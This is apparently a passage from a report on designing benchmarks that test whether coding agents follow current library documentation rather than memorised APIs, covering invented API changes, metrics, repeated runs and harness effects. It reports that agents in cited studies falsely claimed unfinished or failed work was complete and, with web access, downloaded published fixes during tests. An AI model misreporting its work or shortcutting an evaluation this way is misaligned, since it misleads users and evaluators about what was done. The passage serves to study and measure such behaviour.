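GPT-4 produced most of the material. It first proposed an update to a function, which for NumPy's `argsort` might be a `reverse` argument that controls the sorting order. It then wrote the documentation, the tests and a new version of the function. The new version usually called the original and adjusted the input or output. The researchers kept a new function only if it passed at least 70 percent of its tests and passed more of them than the original did. They also removed duplicates and trivial updates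 by hand.

An answer counts as using the update only if it passes all tests with the new function and fails at least one with the old function. Searching the answer for the name `argsort` would not be enough, because an answer could call the function without the new argument.

| Tasks solved in one attempt | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests, no documentation | 54.1% | 51.8% |
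| Passes the tests, with documentation | 63.9% | 68.4% |
| Passes and uses the update, no documentation | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Passes and uses the update, with documentation | 34.1% | 58.7% |

Documentation raised these models' scores by about 10 and 17 points on ordinary tests, and by about 31 and 56 points when the answer also had to use the update. Without documentation, the models solved more than half the tasks by working around a function they didn't know had changed. The stricter score better measures whether a model used the documentation, but it rejects some programs that would satisfy a user. This problem largely disappears if the invented change breaks the old code, as removing a function does, and leaves no easy workaround.

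Invented changes are less realistic than real ones, as Liu, Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. They would have preferred updates written by software engineers, but in early attempts they found it very hard to think of creative and realistic ones. Their method also works poorly for libraries whose tests need a lot of preparation, such as those for machine learning. The documentation for each update describes one change and averages only 129 tokens, whereas an agent doing a real upgrade may have to find one relevant sentence in pages of release notes.

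An invented change also lacks the bug reports, forum answers and migrated projects that follow a real one, so an agent that searches the web finds only the old version. The agent might then reasonably suspect the local documentation, much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected correct messages about new releases.

Renaming a whole library is another way to keep a model from relying on memory. *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a copy of pandas called monkey, in which `pandas.DataFrame.isin` became `monkey.KnowledgeFrame.iscontain`. Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, could write the pandas call but not the renamed one. This tests whether a model can learn an API from documentation, but not whether documentation can override memory, because the model has no older version of monkey to remember. Testing whether documentation overrides memory requires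 an edited library that keeps its familiar name.

A company's unpublished library would be more realistic than either, but *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (2022) reports that finding one for a benchmark is extremely difficult. Two of the study's three libraries were imitations, and all three had fewer than 200 APIs.

Researchers can recover some realism by copying the form of real changes. For instance, they could take glob's move from default to named exports, make the same change in another package, and mention it among other changes in release notes of ordinary length. They could also include a few real changes that pass the memory check. If agents rank very differently on the real and invented changes, the invented ones are probably measuring something other than how agents handle real changes. Researchers also need to keep the edited library private or make new changes for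 each round. CodeUpdateArena is public, so later models may have trained on it.

### An installed package is documentation too

An agent without a README can still read the library's code. Next.js' *test*, a code change, added two evaluations to the framework's repository. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 had to adopt a set of features called Cache Components. In the run without special documentation, the model didn't open the guides in the package, but it worked out the migration by inspecting the package's internal code. Because it didn't have to rely on memory, its score is weak evidence of what it remembered.

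A test needs two versions of "no documentation". In one, the agent can read the installed package, but the guides, README and descriptions in the code have been removed. In the other, the package is on a separate machine that runs the tests, and the agent can't read it. The difference in scores shows how much the agent learns from source code. Error messages from the second machine can still reveal that a name is missing, so a pure test of memory should also withhold them until the agent has finished.

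Network access can also spoil the comparison. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), agents had web access while working on tasks from public repositories. In 71 percent of those runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded these runs and cut off the network. An invented change has no published fix to download, but the public documentation describes the unedited library, so web access would turn a "no documentation" condition into a "wrong version" condition.

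The library may supply documentation itself. Next.js restores its notice in AGENTS.md if someone deletes it, so researchers who want the agent to find the guides unaided have to set `agentRules: false` in the project's configuration, according to Next.js.

### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Stale-use rate | Runs with an outdated call, divided by all runs on changed APIs |
| Gain from documentation | Success rate with correct documentation minus the rate without it, on the same tasks |
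| Lookup before first edit | Runs that open relevant material before editing the affected code, divided by all runs |
| Version check | Runs that check the installed version before writing the call, divided by all runs |
| Truthful reporting | Final reports that match the log and the code, divided by all final reports |

The stale-use rate should include every run on a changed API, even those that use neither the old nor the new form. Leaving out such answers is a weakness of Wang and colleagues' deprecated usage rate. On tasks with unchanged APIs, the test should also count unnecessary edits, because otherwise an agent that replaced every familiar call would score well.

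An agent that already solves 95 percent of the tasks from memory can gain at most 5 percentage points from documentation, however well it reads. But the same gain on a private copy, where the agent starts near zero, means that it made almost no use of the documentation.

Lookups are easy to count in a log but harder to interpret. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) sorted every command that touched a library into categories such as searching, reading documentation and reading source code. With the least prescriptive prompt, agents searched the library before writing any code in 44 percent of runs and never touched it in 23.7 percent. With the most prescriptive prompt, they always searched first. Agents read source code in 23 percent of runs at the lowest reasoning effort and 81 percent at the highest.

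More lookups don't necessarily mean a better agent. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 read 1.4 library files per run and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read 4.9. According to the study, agents verify APIs they remember, so a model with a good memory may need only one quick search. If an agent searches for an exact function name before that name has appeared in the session, it probably remembered the name.

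An agent's statements about its own knowledge are poor evidence of what it remembers. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), agents claimed to know the tests of libraries such as PyJWT before opening any of the code or tests. The study treats these statements only as claims of familiarity, because a log can't establish whether the knowledge came from training.

The agent's final report can be wrong too. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to build a reusable library. Some put the functions directly into a demonstration program instead, then reported that the library was complete. In *Experience Rot*, agents reported nearly all of their failed tasks as done. Researchers can score truthfulness by checking specific claims against the log, such as claims that the agent read a guide, ran the tests or replaced every old call.

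When a language model does the scoring, a person should check some of its decisions. In the Cache Components run, the automatic score was 7 out of 7, but the Next.js developers found that the log supported only five of the criteria. The grading model had credited the agent with using error messages to find the necessary changes, although the agent had edited every affected page before its first build.

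### What counts as correct

A test should judge code by how it behaves with the installed library, because that is the library the user's program will use. If the README for the private copy lists `omit` but the package accepts only `exclude`, a program that uses `omit` includes the wrong files. Marking that program correct because it matches the README would reward the agent for broken code.

There is good reason to follow the documentation even when the code behaves differently, because the documentation describes what maintainers intend to keep, while observed behavior may be an accident. glob's maintainers state that its results are never sorted, but on one computer the files may happen to arrive in alphabetical order. An agent that relies on this order can pass every test there and fail elsewhere. A documented feature may also fail because of a bug that the maintainers will soon fix.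 The notice that Next.js adds to AGENTS.md includes the instruction "Heed deprecation notices," which covers calls that still work but won't for long.

An agent that always follows the project's documents is also predictable, and a team can correct its behavior by correcting a document. If the agent instead judges which documents to trust, it will sometimes reject a correct one.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) tested agents on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. In *Agent-Diff*, they argue that for the agent, the published contract defines correctness, not the implementation. This makes sense for a remote service whose code the agent can't read. However, they checked their copies against the real services, so actual behavior still determined whether a copy was right. They also graded agents by comparing the stored data before and after each task, not by whether the agents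 had followed the documented steps.

These arguments justify testing more behavior, but not letting the documentation override the test results. For instance, a test can shuffle glob's results so that code relying on their order fails. A separate score can then record whether the code follows the maintainers' current advice. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* already reports a lenient and a strict score in this way.

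When the documentation conflicts with the package, the agent should ideally write code that works with the package and tell the user about the conflict. If the documentation has been altered for the test, a harmful action should count as a failure even if the finished program passes every check. Comparing the state of the whole system before and after the run, as Pysklo and colleagues do, can catch harmful side effects.

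### Two agents, as an illustration

In this invented example, agent A follows correct documentation in 95 percent of tasks and wrong documentation in 90 percent. Agent B follows correct documentation in 85 percent and wrong documentation in 20 percent.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct documentation | 95% | 85% |
| Follows wrong documentation | 90% | 20% |
| Average obedience, equal numbers of each | 92.5% | 52.5% |
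| Difference | 5 points | 65 points |

Agent A ranks first if the test measures how often agents follow the documentation, and it also leads by 10 points if the test includes only correct documentation. But A behaves almost the same way whether the documentation is right or wrong, so B ranks far ahead when the test measures how well agents tell the two apart.

Which agent a user should prefer depends on how often the documentation is wrong. Call that share q, and assume for simplicity that an agent makes an error whenever it ignores correct documentation or follows wrong documentation:

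```
error rate of A = (1 − q) × 5%  + q × 90%
error rate of B = (1 − q) × 15% + q × 20%
```

The two rates are equal when q is 12.5 percent. Below that, A makes fewer errors, and above it, B does.

The errors may not be equally harmful, though. If an agent ignores correct documentation and calls a function that no longer exists, it may lose a minute to an error message. If it follows wrong documentation and the code fails silently, the user may lose data. The next table gives the expected harm over 100 tasks, counting each time an agent ignores correct documentation as 1 unit.

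| Documentation that is wrong | A, equal costs | B, equal costs | A, following wrong documentation costs 10 | B, following wrong documentation costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 16.9 |
| 5% | 9.3 | 15.3 | 49.8 | 24.3 |
| 12.5% | 15.6 | 15.6 | 116.9 | 38.1 |
| 25% | 26.3 | 16.3 | 228.8 | 61.3 |

If following wrong documentation does ten times as much harm, B becomes the better choice once about 1.4 percent of the documentation is wrong. If it does only a fifth as much harm, because the mistake causes an immediate error that the agent can fix, A remains the better choice until about 42 percent is wrong.

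Real error rates may well fall in the range where the cost is the deciding factor. The 2 to 4 percent rate of wrong file references that Ghimire and Damian found would fall in that range, though the rate for API descriptions could be quite different. An average rate is a poor guide for altered documentation, since an attacker can choose projects whose agents are likely to follow it.

A test should report both rates, not just the difference between them, and let users decide how much each kind of error matters. An agent that followed correct documentation in 65 percent of tasks and never followed wrong documentation would also score 65 points, but it would ignore correct documentation in 35 percent of tasks.

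### How many tasks and attempts

On a small benchmark, a single task can change the score noticeably. The percentages in the current Next.js table are all consistent with a set of 28 tasks, where each task is worth 3.6 points. Grok 4.7 scores 96 percent without AGENTS.md and five other agents score 100, a difference of one task. If the tasks are a random sample of similar work, a perfect score on 28 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of about 88 percent.

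Next.js also scores by pass@4, which can hide unreliable first attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the formula for the expected score on a task, where p is the chance of success in one attempt:

```
pass@k               = 1 − (1 − p)^k
all k attempts pass  = p^k
```

| Success in one attempt | At least one of four passes | All four pass |
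|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 75% | 99.6% | 32% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 81% |

An agent that ignores the documentation in three of four attempts would still get credit for most tasks under pass@4. Users usually run an agent once, so the average success rate of single attempts is the better main score. In a small example from Dementyev, Kryukov and Petrov, a model succeeded in five of six runs across two tasks, which is 83 percent by run but 100 percent by pass@3. Ruby on Rails now averages the runs of each task and then averages the tasks.

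Real agents' results vary a good deal between attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation remained at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. One agent solved 34.4 percent of tasks in an average attempt, but 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts and 15.5 percent in all five.

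Other studies also found that agents' results vary between runs. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to pass all three attempts instead of at least one. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same agent five times on each of 32 test cases, and the agent passed 16 of them in some runs but not others.

A test needs more runs to detect a smaller effect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point improvement on their 500 tasks takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. The effects of documentation are often much larger. With 50 tasks of each kind and one attempt per task, agent B's difference of 65 points would have a margin of error of about 15 points, and agent A's difference of 5 points would have a margin of about 10. A test of this size would easily distinguish the two agents,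 but it couldn't distinguish B from an agent with a difference of 55 points.

Repeated attempts at a task show only how consistent the agent is on that task, so they can't replace additional tasks. Liu and Han therefore average the scores from each task's attempts and calculate the uncertainty across tasks. A test should also pair every task with every kind of documentation, so that an unusually hard task lowers all the scores equally.

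Running all 24 combinations on 50 tasks, with five attempts at each, would take 6,000 runs per agent. According to Kryukov and Petrov, the 504 runs in the first Rails report cost $491. At a similar price, the whole test would cost about $6,000 per agent. A smaller version could use the private copy with all six kinds of documentation and the original library with only three (none, correct documentation in the prompt, and mistaken documentation). These nine combinations would need 2,250 runs per agent and still separate memory from reading.

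### Keeping the harness fixed

The harness can change the result, but not always in the same direction. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated some of the runs without changes. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of about as many tasks as repeating a run in the same harness, a median of 13 percent in both cases. No harness was consistently best, though some did better or worse with particular models. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of tasks, and led one of them by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest.

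The largest gap between harnesses in DepBench was 14.8 points, with GPT-5.5. This is bigger than the variation Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs, so it is probably a real effect of that combination of model and harness. But DepBench ran each combination only once, and the result may not carry over to other models. Liu and Han estimate that a test with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

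Lookup rates may be more sensitive to the harness than success rates, because the harness gives the model instructions on which tools it has and when to use them. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) recorded the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five harnesses sent to its model. In one release of Claude Code, the user's sentence made up 0.03 percent of the request, and most of the rest was instructions and tool descriptions. This text changes between releases, and Paixão and colleagues cite research in which rewording a tool's description changed how often models used it.

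If the harness updates automatically halfway through a test, the result could look like an effect of the documentation. Researchers should keep the harness version constant, save the full instructions it sends, and test the different kinds of documentation in random order. Repeating the private-copy comparisons in a second harness would show whether an agent's habit of checking comes from the model or depends on the harness.
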